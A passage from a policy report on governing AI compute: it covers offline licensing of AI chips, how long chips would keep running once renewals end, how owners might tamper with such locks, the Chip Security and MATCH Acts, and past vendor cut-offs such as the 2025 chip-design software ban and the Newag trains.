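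3. When a chip starts, it confirms that its maker signed the firmware and then looks in its memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the signature is genuine, the device number is its own, the allowance makes sense and the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports this and refuses to compute.

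Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use that up in 500,000 seconds, a little under six days.

The regulator stops a chip by withholding licences, not by sending a command, so an owner gains nothing by unplugging the network cable.

Petrie would have a regulator decide who gets licences, because a chip maker might be reluctant to refuse a customer and face the bad publicity. The maker would only pass the licences on. A government would then control the switch, although the switch would still depend on firmware that only the maker can sign.

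A chip loses the rest of its current licence when it is powered off, which is a drawback for honest owners. An owner who restarted a chip on the second day of a six-day licence would lose about four days' work. Owners would want spare licences to cover this, but spares would also let a hostile owner keep using its chips after renewals ended.

### Could existing chips do it?

The design needs three hardware features. Firmware verification, the signature check that Nvidia's GPUs already make, stops the owner from running their own version without the licence check. Rollback protection makes the chip reject signed versions from before the licence check existed. Secure non-volatile memory stores the device number and a record of used licences. It keeps its contents without power, and the owner can't easily alter them.

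Nvidia's H100 appears to have all three. Petrie inferred this from an Nvidia product brief that describes firmware authentication and rollback protection, which needs secure memory. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year. Chips with purpose-built hardware would take two to four years. He called the development estimate rough because the details of the chips aren't public.

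The chip's secure memory may be too small to record every used licence. Petrie suggested recording them in spare eFuses, bits that can be set once and never reset, and guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds free. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years could accept a licence only every 18 days on average, and every restart would use up another bit. Licences that each allowed more use would solve this, but the chip would then run for longer after renewals ended.

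He also proposed a version that needs no such record. Each time the chip started, it would create a new request containing random data for the regulator to sign. An old signature would not work, but the owner would need a new one from the regulator after every restart.

Later researchers broadened the idea and made fewer promises about timing. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting in 2025 on a workshop with hardware-security researchers, described chips that would slow down instead of stopping, or lose only one ability, such as fast memory transfers. They suggested metering several quantities, such as energy and arithmetic operations, so that tampering with one meter would show up as a mismatch. They also raised the possibility of several countries issuing licences jointly. But they called research on licensing AI chips "nascent" and left open how well existing secure-boot technology would protect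 such a scheme.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) made offline licensing one part of a "Compute Pause Button", an international system for halting the largest training runs. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI was a co-author. The system also needs chip registries, checks on buyers and limits on production, and they argue that it would fail if any part were missing. They concede that some mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy. In 2026 most of the visible progress was in locating chips, which is easier than licensing them.

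### What happens when renewals stop

A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would do about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds. A licence for 30 days of full use would therefore allow that many operations.

Suppose a country's chips all run at full speed on 30-day licences with evenly spread renewal dates. If the regulator stops renewing them, about a thirtieth of the original fleet halts each day. Half the fleet is still running on day 15 and none on day 30. Over the month, the fleet does 15 days' worth of its normal work.

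A fleet of 100,000 such chips would still do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations after the cut-off. O'Gara and colleagues note that a US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The owner could therefore lose every chip within a month and still finish a very large training run, if it started immediately and gave up most other work.

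Shorter licences would leave less, and spare ones would leave far more.

| What each chip holds when renewals end | Last chip stops | Work the fleet still does |
|---|---|---|
| A partly used 1-day licence | Day 1 | Half a day's worth |
| A partly used 7-day licence | Day 7 | 3.5 days' worth |
| A partly used 30-day licence | Day 30 | 15 days' worth |
| A partly used 30-day licence and one spare | Day 60 | 45 days' worth |
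| A partly used 30-day licence and three spares | Day 120 | 105 days' worth |

To prevent hoarding, Petrie suggests requiring owners to prove by attestation that their chips have used their earlier licences before they receive more. This would limit the stock of spare licences but not eliminate it, since a careful owner needs a few to cover restarts.

How quickly a cut-off takes effect also depends on the renewal dates. If the regulator renewed every licence on the first of the month, a cut-off decided on the 2nd would have no effect for about four weeks, while one decided on the 29th would stop the whole fleet within days. Spreading renewals across the month makes the result more predictable and ensures that some chips stop almost immediately.

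### Which chips would carry the mechanism?

All of this assumes that the whole fleet needs licences. Suppose instead that a country runs one million ordinary AI chips and doubles its fleet every year by buying only chips that need licences. Licensed chips would make up half of the fleet after one year and 75 percent after two. If renewals ended then, the country would fall back to the million chips it started with. It would lose 75 percent of its computing power if all the chips were equally fast, and about 86 percent if each new chip did twice the work of an old one.

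Withholding licences would not affect a rival that had bought no licensed chips. The United States could therefore gain this leverage over China only by selling it chips, which would strengthen the industry it wants to be able to stop. Petrie presents such sales as an incentive for chip makers, who might be allowed to sell to customers that export controls now rule out.

The United States recently had a chance to try such licences on a large scale. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. If those chips had needed monthly licences, the United States would have had real control over them after delivery. But Chinese buyers might not have wanted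 chips with that condition, given how their government reacted to a mere suspicion about the H20.

Chips already in use are harder to cover, because somebody has to install the new firmware. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it, or that owners who refused could lose their warranty or their favourable treatment in future export applications. Those penalties could persuade a cloud company in Malaysia that hopes to buy more chips next year, but a Chinese company that can't buy them anyway would have no reason to install firmware that can switch off its own chips.

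Licensing would be more useful against smuggling. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smuggled chips often go to a shell company in Malaysia or another third country. The company has them relabelled, ships them to China and then disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that a single shipment can contain 10,000 GPUs. If every new chip needed a new licence each month, the shell company would have to stay in business and keep lying about where the chips were. An inspector who found an empty data centre could have the renewals stopped.

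### Would it hold against the chip's owner?

Chip security has mostly protected a chip's owner from other people. O'Gara and colleagues point out that offline licensing reverses this, because the owner may be the attacker. The owner has the chip in its own building and can take as long as it likes to attack it.

Petrie most readily concedes that physical tampering is a weakness. An owner might interfere with the meter, the halting mechanism or the memory that records used licences. He thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is a fair argument about a smuggler, but a government could spend more time on the work. If one technician took a day to free one chip, 500 technicians would need 200 days to free 100,000. At $30,000 a chip, they would recover $3 billion of hardware.

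Inspections and tamper-evident packaging could expose tampering by an owner who wants to keep a good reputation. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish such owners from "openly adversarial" ones, who will spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A country that had just lost its licences would be openly adversarial and would be unlikely to let inspectors in. For these cases they mention automatic defences, such as a chip that disables itself when it detects tampering, but they treat reliable protection against tampering as an unsolved research problem.

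A firmware flaw would be worse than a physical attack, because an owner who found one could use it on every chip at once. Petrie warns that one faulty release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips that were never updated. A regulator could refuse to renew licences until owners installed the fix, but this would have no effect on an owner whose chips no longer needed licences. He therefore recommends outside audits before release and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately.

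Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue genuine-looking licences for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key would not be enough. Replacing a stolen key would be awkward because the matching public key is part of the firmware. Every owner would have to install an update, and the owners the regulator most wanted to stop would refuse. A thief with the chip maker's own signing key could do more damage by approving firmware with no licence check at all, and a bribed employee could do much the same.

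Forging a licence without a key is the least promising way around the system, because modern digital signatures are extremely hard to fake. As long as the chip's memory is secure, the device and licence numbers also prevent an owner from sharing a genuine licence between chips or using it twice. Getting real licences under a false name would usually be easier.

Offline licensing would probably work well against thieves, smugglers and companies that still want to do business with the United States. It might delay a government with good laboratories by months, but nobody can say how many, because no team of that quality has publicly tested such a lock on an AI chip.

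### Could an outsider seize the switch?

Nvidia warned in 2025 that hackers could seize a built-in control, and claimed there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

This applies less to offline licensing than to a remote stop. A hacker who seized a remote stop could shut down chips across the world in minutes, whereas stealing the regulator's licensing key would mainly let him keep chips running, because a licence permits a chip to run. To halt chips, he could try to block renewals by knocking the regulator's servers offline. With 30-day licences and evenly spread renewals, half the chips would still be running after 15 days, which leaves time to repair the servers or deliver licences by hand, but with one-day licences, half would stop within 12 hours.

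An attacker with the maker's firmware key would have much more power, but this risk exists even without licensing, and the attacker would still have to get owners to install a harmful update. Licensing would help the attacker in one way, because every chip would already contain tested code for stopping the chip.

The mechanism also doesn't have to be secret, which answers part of Nvidia's objection. Petrie published his, and wants researchers independent of the chip makers to try to break it. But openness would not reassure a foreign buyer who is worried about the American government itself. A company in the Gulf or Europe would depend on that government's goodwill every month, however well the government guarded its keys.

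Issuing licences jointly could help with this, depending on how many signatures each licence needs. If three governments all had to sign, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. If two of the three were enough, it would take two refusals to stop the chips and two stolen keys to forge a licence.

### The industry's objections and the replies

The public argument has mostly concerned tracking chips, because that is what Congress has proposed. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups asked Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act. Transformer reported that they wanted a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker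 Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

Supporters of the bill reply that the technology exists. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. It also complains of a "Catch-22", because the trade groups want proof that tracking works globally before they will accept a law that would put it into use.

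The cost looks modest, and Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that tracking could be introduced in as little as six months. It would need 100 to 500 servers in known places to measure how quickly chips respond. Each would cost about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Grunewald's colleagues estimated that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars.

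Nvidia seems to agree in private that the idea is feasible. Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman, said its representatives reacted to it with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. In late November 2026, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence in some foreign data centres, which makes it harder to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible.

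None of this shows that licensing is ready, and a lock that stops the chip is still new and untested. In 2025, Foster said that the technology for tracking already existed, but PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* added "even if not the disablement".

The trade groups' commercial objection also applies more strongly to licensing than to location tracking. Transformer reported a concern that foreign governments would distrust tracked chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Buyers who dislike a chip that reports its country will dislike one with an expiring licence even more. They may accept slower chips for work that must not be interrupted, which weakens the usual reply that Huawei is far behind in quality and scale.

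Export Compliance Daily reported in August 2025 that some technology policy experts fear compulsory tracking would eventually lead to more intrusive controls. Foster's plans give some support to that fear.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Eight House members from both parties introduced their version of the Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. The Act would require makers of advanced AI chips to be able to verify where exported chips are, and to report credible information that chips have been diverted. The 2025 version gave them 180 days after the law took effect.

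The Act does not require chips to have an off-switch or to send a signal. Site inspections or sworn statements from companies would be accepted in place of a signal, according to Infobae's account of the MIT Technology Review article. A signal is the hardest of the three to evade, and in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that it was also the cheapest.

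According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a think-tank analysis, one draft of the bill went further and prohibited features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. It also put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 still required the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

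Supporters are now trying to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. As of October 2026, the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had been approved only by its Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The Senate's version includes the Chip Security Act, the Match Act on chipmaking equipment and a third bill on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

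The Nvidia scandal has improved the Act's chances. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were circulating revised wording, and that the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the proposed chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent.

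On 4 December The Korea Times still described the Act as a proposal with bipartisan support. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the defence bill may itself run into trouble, because Congress disagrees about how much to spend and about military action against Iran. If the Act does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

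### Foster's plan for compulsory licences

In early May 2025, Foster described to Reuters a bill that combined tracking with the rule against booting unlicensed chips. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored later that month, included only the tracking.

Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would bring back the licence check. His party will control both houses of Congress by then, but the president, who has not endorsed even the tracking bill, could veto it.

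The published description doesn't say when a chip would check its licence or whether the licence would expire, and these details determine whether the government could switch off chips already in use. If a chip checked its licence only once, at installation, the rule would stop many smuggled chips but give the government no power over chips it had already approved. If a chip checked at every start, the government could stop it only when it restarted. Only a licence that expires, as in Petrie's design, would let the government stop a running data centre by not renewing the licence.

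Foster has also not said publicly whether owners would have to update existing chips or who would issue the licences. The tracking law could help whoever issues them. If the issuer refused to renew a licence without confirming the chip's location, a smuggled chip's licence would expire even if nobody ever found the chip.

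## What happened when vendors cut customers off in other cases?

No government is known to have disabled AI chips by refusing to renew a licence. But chip-design tools already run on licences that expire, and in May 2025 the US government stopped the makers of these tools from supplying customers in China. This is the closest precedent for a cut-off of AI computing, although it lasted only about six weeks. Cases involving farm machines, trains and office software are less similar, but they show some things that the 2025 episode was too short to reveal.

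### Chip-design software for China, 2025

On 23 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, told Cadence that it needed a government permit to supply chip-design software to anyone in China or to Chinese military users anywhere. Cadence described the order in a filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. The bureau notified Siemens the same day (Hemmelgarn, 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*), and Synopsys received its letter from the bureau on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025).

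The bureau appears to have used "is informed" letters, which impose a permit requirement on a single company, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). One letter reportedly cited the risk of military use. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) instead describes the restrictions as Washington's response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports.

The companies complied within days. On 30 May Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services, and said it had disabled Chinese customers' access to its support portal, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025). The restrictions also covered employees of global companies working at sites in China. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) quotes a source at a Chinese chip designer as saying that by 29 May Cadence's software and Calibre, a Siemens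 tool, could no longer be downloaded.

When the three major vendors of chip-design software cut off Chinese customers, installed copies kept working normally until the customer's licence expired, according to Ruan (2025), *EDA对华出口管制解除 全球三大厂商恢复供应*, a report for China's Securities Times. Customers couldn't place new orders, get additional services, renew expired licence keys, or update the ready-made circuit designs they licensed for use in their own chips.

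The cut-off would therefore have spread gradually as the keys expired. Until the vendors moved to rentals, roughly between 2005 and 2015, designers could buy a tool outright and keep using an old version, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Synopsys's contracts typically run for two to three and a half years, with a new key each year, according to the Chinese site Mydrivers, cited in TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). Mydrivers concluded that Chinese customers could use the tools at least until their contracts ended. That seems inconsistent with annual keys, because a customer whose key expired would need a new one even with two years left on the contract.

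The University of Michigan risked losing access to Synopsys software a month before the ban. Its engineering computing service, CAEN, had renewed the licences, but the new files had not arrived and the old ones were due to expire at midnight on 30 April. CAEN's *Resolved* (2025) warned users of a possible outage affecting a long list of programs. Synopsys granted an extension of a few days, which a Chinese chip designer under the ban could not have expected.

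Suppose every Synopsys customer in China held a one-year key and the renewal dates were spread evenly. The ban on Synopsys lasted 34 days, so about 9 percent of customers would have needed a new key during it. A six-month ban would have affected half of them, and a year-long ban would have affected all of them. Kundojjala and colleagues put the design time for an advanced chip at 12 to 24 months, so nearly every project's key would have expired before the design was finished.

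TrendForce reported that by mid-June Synopsys had resumed some sales of hardware and circuit designs, but not of its main design tools. Ruan found that access to the tools also improved from the middle of the month, although customers still could not renew licences at the end of June. On 2 July the US government withdrew the order, and Synopsys began restoring access. The company expected to resume full support within three business days, TrendForce reported.

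Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys's chief executive, told investors in September that Chinese customers were still hesitant after the restriction ended. They were asking whether to sign multi-year contracts and whether they could finish a chip once they had started it. Revenue from Synopsys's circuit designs fell 8 percent from a year earlier, to $428 million, though Ghazi also blamed a large manufacturing customer and the company's own planning.

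On 3 June a Shanghai developer of design tools began offering free trials of its main products, and another Chinese company followed on 20 June, according to Ruan. The Wire China later reported that the ban had benefited domestic developers. TrendForce estimated that China met only a little over 10 percent of its own needs in 2024. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association conceded that Chinese tools did not yet cover the whole design process, but urged chip designers to use them anyway.

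Beijing also tried to prevent another cutoff. In July it approved Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of the simulation company Ansys on eight conditions, according to Caixin's *China Approves Synopsys–Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025). The conditions bar the two companies from terminating or refusing to renew existing agreements with Chinese customers, the South China Morning Post reported. If Washington repeated its order, Synopsys could hardly comply without breaking those conditions.

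### Farm machines stolen from Melitopol, 2022

In the best-known case of captured machines being disabled remotely, Russian troops took the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in early 2022 and emptied a John Deere farm machinery dealership. They shipped the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found that they could not use them because somebody had locked them. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by Fylyppov and Lister for CNN, bases this account on the word of a local businessman.

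The stolen farm machines carried GPS, so the dealer could track them to a village near Grozny, according to DW. The Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose equipment was also stolen, said the machines had been locked remotely. But *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) reports that only some of the 27 machines were disabled. It is also unclear whether Deere or the dealer sent the command.

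The thieves had evidently left the data link working, since somebody could still track the machines. An occupier who had read about the incident would look for the link first. The businessman told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to bypass the lock, but nobody has established whether they succeeded. That August, a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed at the DEF CON hacking conference that he could take full control of the touchscreen computer in a Deere tractor. This is a step towards defeating such locks, but he didn't demonstrate defeating one on a remotely locked harvester.

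### Polish trains that stopped after a repair

The Newag case shows how a skilled owner can respond to a lock hidden in a machine's software. In 2022 an independent Polish workshop, SPS, serviced several Impuls trains built by Newag for the regional railway of Lower Silesia. SPS had followed the maintenance manual and the trains' computers reported no fault, yet the trains wouldn't move.

SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers. They compared the software of working and non-working trains, and by August, after about three months, they could get the trains running again. They described the work publicly in December 2023, including in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. They said the software locked a train if it stood still for too long. Some versions also checked whether the train was at the GPS coordinates of a competitor's workshop.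 In some trains, an undocumented sequence of buttons in the driver's cab released the lock.

Newag denied building any such locks into the trains, suggested that hackers had interfered with them, and sued both SPS and the researchers. Dragon Sector replied that it had not altered the trains' control software.

If Dragon Sector is right, the condition that disabled the train was built in from the start, so the maker didn't need to send a command or let a licence expire. Disconnecting the train from its maker would not have helped, because it could still receive GPS signals. A hidden condition in a lithography machine or GPU firmware would give a vendor the same advantage. It would also have the same weakness, because the owner has a copy of the code and can study it for as long as necessary.

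### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 22 July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, including Outlook email and Teams messaging. Nayara runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in western India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of the company. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara on 18 July. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data although it had paid for its licences, and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend service.

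The company moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and asked the Delhi High Court to intervene. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had ruled, so the suspension lasted about eight days. The refinery kept operating throughout. Reuters reported that it had reduced its output because shipowners and buyers were avoiding it, not because its email was down.

### Western software in Russia since 2022

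Microsoft, Oracle and the German business software maker SAP suspended new sales in Russia within about ten days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Existing customers mostly kept the software they had. Copies of Windows and SAP's programs on Russian companies' own servers kept working, but without the usual support and often without updates. Microsoft's download pages stopped working for visitors from Russia that June, but users could get around the block with a VPN, which disguises a computer's location.

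Many Russian companies also kept Microsoft's cloud services until the spring of 2024, losing them only after the European Union had banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russia. Microsoft could have closed those accounts in an afternoon two years earlier. The companies used the time to move data and look for replacements.

President Putin signed a decree in March 2022 that barred state bodies and many state-owned companies from using foreign software in critical infrastructure from 2025. Replacement was slow, and large Russian companies were still running old copies of SAP's software years after SAP said it would leave Russia.

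### What the cases have in common

| Case | Type of cut-off | How fast it took effect | What kept working | How the customer coped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software, China, 2025 | Service withdrawal, with licence expiry to follow | Downloads and support within days; tools only as keys ran out | Installed tools with a valid key | Used existing licences, tried Chinese tools | US order withdrawn after about six weeks |
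| Farm machines, Melitopol, 2022 | Remote stop | Before the thieves could use them | Possibly some of the 27 machines | Reportedly hired consultants | Unknown |
| Newag trains, Poland, 2022 | Hidden condition in the software, according to Dragon Sector | When the condition was met | Trains that had not met it | Hired hackers | Trains ran again after about three months; lawsuits followed |
| Nayara, India, 2025 | Closed cloud accounts | At once | The refinery | Changed email provider, went to court | Microsoft restored service after about eight days |
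| Western software, Russia, since 2022 | Service withdrawal, later closed cloud accounts | Sales within days; many cloud accounts after two years | Installed copies | Old versions, VPNs, domestic software | Continuing |

Cloud services can stop at once, as Nayara found. Installed products often keep working, as the design tools in China and the business software in Russia did, but the harvesters and trains were also installed products, and they stopped completely. The outcome depended on whether the product contained a mechanism that could stop it, and whether that mechanism needed a connection. A vendor that can cut off a cloud customer instantly may still take two years to do it, as happened in Russia.

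The Newag trains show that an owner can sometimes defeat a software lock within months, but they are weak evidence that owners could restore other machines as fast. They are the only such success among these cases, and the lock's designers may never have expected an expert to examine it. Nayara got its services back after going to court, and the Chinese chip designers got theirs back because the US government reversed its decision. Nobody knows what became of the harvesters. The memory maker YMTC recovered from the withdrawal of American engineers in 2022, but this took years and depended mainly on changing suppliers and methods.

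The effect on other customers depends on what else they can buy. Chinese chip designers could try domestic tools, though these were incomplete, and the Russian government ordered a switch to local software. By contrast, Newag has kept winning orders in Poland, where few companies build such trains, and there is no sign that farmers abandoned Deere over the Melitopol case. Many may have liked the idea that a stolen harvester wouldn't start. A cut-off frightens customers most when they can imagine being the next target, as Chinese companies had reason to after the 2025 order.

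### How lithography machines and GPU fleets differ

A lithography machine would be much harder to return to service than a train. A train could carry passengers once Dragon Sector had released its lock, but an EUV machine would still need recalibration and a supply of parts. Its owner also could not change suppliers within days, as Nayara did with its email. These differences favour the vendor and suggest that three months is too optimistic for restoring an EUV machine with a lock of similar quality.

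A modern harvester has its own mobile connection, which an untrained thief may not notice, but engineers at a fab or data centre control the link to the vendor and would know how to disconnect it. The Melitopol case is therefore a fair model only for a captured fab in Taiwan, and only if the occupiers forgot to disconnect the fab from the vendor.

The Dragon Sector researchers in Poland worked on a few dozen trains, so they could have fixed each one individually, even if it was slow. The owner of 100,000 GPUs would need a fix that software could copy to every chip. Nvidia's signed firmware makes such a fix harder to develop, while Dragon Sector found a way to unlock the trains that their software already accepted.

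But the owner of a large GPU fleet would have more to spend than SPS, a regional workshop that could afford three specialists. A government could assign hundreds if it lost most of its AI computing, and it could start before the cut-off by buying the same chips and testing them in a laboratory.

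## Who would have to agree to a shutdown, and how fast could they act?

In May 2025 the US government cut Chinese chip designers off from new design software by writing to three suppliers, who complied within days. A letter to ASML would not have worked as fast, because ASML is Dutch and its own government licenses most of what it exports. The letters also only required the suppliers to stop supplying, not to disable software that customers had already installed, as a remote shutdown would require.

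### Forbidding service is easier than ordering a stop

Export-control law mainly forbids actions rather than requiring them. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, the main American statute lets the president control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods within American jurisdiction. A company can obey an export ban by doing nothing, but to obey a shutdown order it would have to remotely disable a machine that a customer owns, usually in another country. The power to forbid the sale of a spare part doesn't obviously include the power to order a remote shutdown.

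The US government might be able to make a company disable a customer's equipment under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat "direct and compel" certain dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. No president is known to have used it this way, so it is uncertain whether the act allows such an order.

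Nvidia would be the easiest company to order to shut down its chips, because it is American and no ally would have to agree. But Nvidia says it has no way to disable its chips remotely, so the government would first have to make it write firmware that could. American courts haven't settled whether the government can do this. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI unlocked the phone another way before the courts could decide.

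ASML is harder for Washington to compel. The United States claims authority over some foreign products because they contain American parts or software. Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen* explains that this authority could restrict a Dutch company even where the Dutch government had approved a sale. American officials could use that authority to penalise ASML for repairing a Chinese customer's machine. Ordering ASML's staff in Veldhoven to send a shutdown command would go much further. Officials could threaten to withhold American parts until ASML cooperated, but ASML would presumably turn to the Dutch government before giving in.

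ASML's remote link uses secureWISE, a product of the American company PDF Solutions, so Washington could more easily close the link than send a command over it. Closing it would end remote support, but it would also remove the way to stop the machines remotely.

The Dutch government has shown it can intervene quickly in a chip company. On 30 September 2025 it invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952, to gain the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and it announced this about two weeks later. But the law is meant to keep essential goods available, so it would be an awkward basis for switching machines off. Other Dutch emergency laws might fit a war better. Bloomberg's 2024 story about ASML's assurance did not name a law the government would use.

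ASML could also stop the machines without a government order, but its lawyers would probably object because Dutch and American law both make it a crime to disable someone else's computer without authorisation. A written order from the Dutch government would give ASML some protection in the Netherlands, though not in the customer's country.

The customer's government also matters, because a fab's staff can refuse a remote session. Taiwan's government could block a shutdown by telling TSMC not to cooperate. In 2023 its defence minister rejected the destruction of Taiwanese facilities, and the government has not said publicly whether a reversible shutdown would be more acceptable. China's government would certainly refuse, and it has jurisdiction over ASML's staff and offices in China.

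| Action | Who would carry it out | Clearest legal basis | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| End service by American toolmakers at advanced Chinese fabs | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | US export rules | Nothing, in force since 2022 |
| End ASML's service in China | ASML | Dutch export controls, or US rules on foreign products | Dutch agreement, or a new US rule |
| Stop EUV machines in Taiwan | ASML, probably with TSMC's approval | Possibly Dutch emergency law | A published legal basis and Taiwan's consent |
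| Stop DUV machines in China | ASML, against the owner's wishes | None that is clear | Dutch agreement and a connection the owner can't refuse |
| Disable Nvidia chips in China | Nvidia | Possibly US emergency powers | A court ruling and a working mechanism |
| Stop renewing licences for AI chips | The regulator that issues them | A future licensing law | The law and the licences |

### The MATCH Act

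The United States and its allies have been slow to agree even on a servicing ban. Since October 2022, the United States has barred American toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese fabs. Dutch and Japanese companies can still do so, even on machines they can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Washington gave these allies time to catch up, and more than four years later Congress is trying to set a deadline through the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware).

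Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026. The same day, Senator Pete Ricketts' office announced a Senate version that would also close "servicing" loopholes (*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, formally introduced it on 13 April.

The original U.S. House text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gives allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they don't, American officials must require a licence for any servicing at covered Chinese fabs, and must refuse it. Servicing includes both remote work and visits, and the text lists calibration, repair, training, troubleshooting, and software or firmware updates. To reach foreign companies, the bill extends U.S. authority to machines with any controlled American content. It also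 covers machines containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which probably describes every modern lithography machine.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill applied to five Chinese companies by name: the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei. It also covered other fabs making advanced chips in China, except existing ones owned by foreign companies.

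The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill before approving it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. Its version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 90 more days and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, although it would still cover any of their fabs that make advanced chips.

| | Original House bill | House committee's version | Senate version |
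|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence required, to be refused | Licence required, refusal less explicit | Licence required, to be refused |

Suppose the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026. Under the Senate's version, allies would have until 19 May 2027, more than thirteen months after Baumgartner introduced the bill. Under the House committee's version, with the full extension, they would have until 16 October 2027. The machines would then take perhaps another year to print noticeably worse. So even the faster version would take more than two years from the bill's introduction to reduce China's chip output significantly.

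None of these versions would require anyone to shut a machine down, and the act might even hinder a shutdown. A software update that crippled a machine would still be an update, so ASML would apparently need a licence to send it. Chinese fabs would also have little reason to stay connected to ASML once they no longer got service that way.

### Opposition in the Netherlands and the rest of Europe

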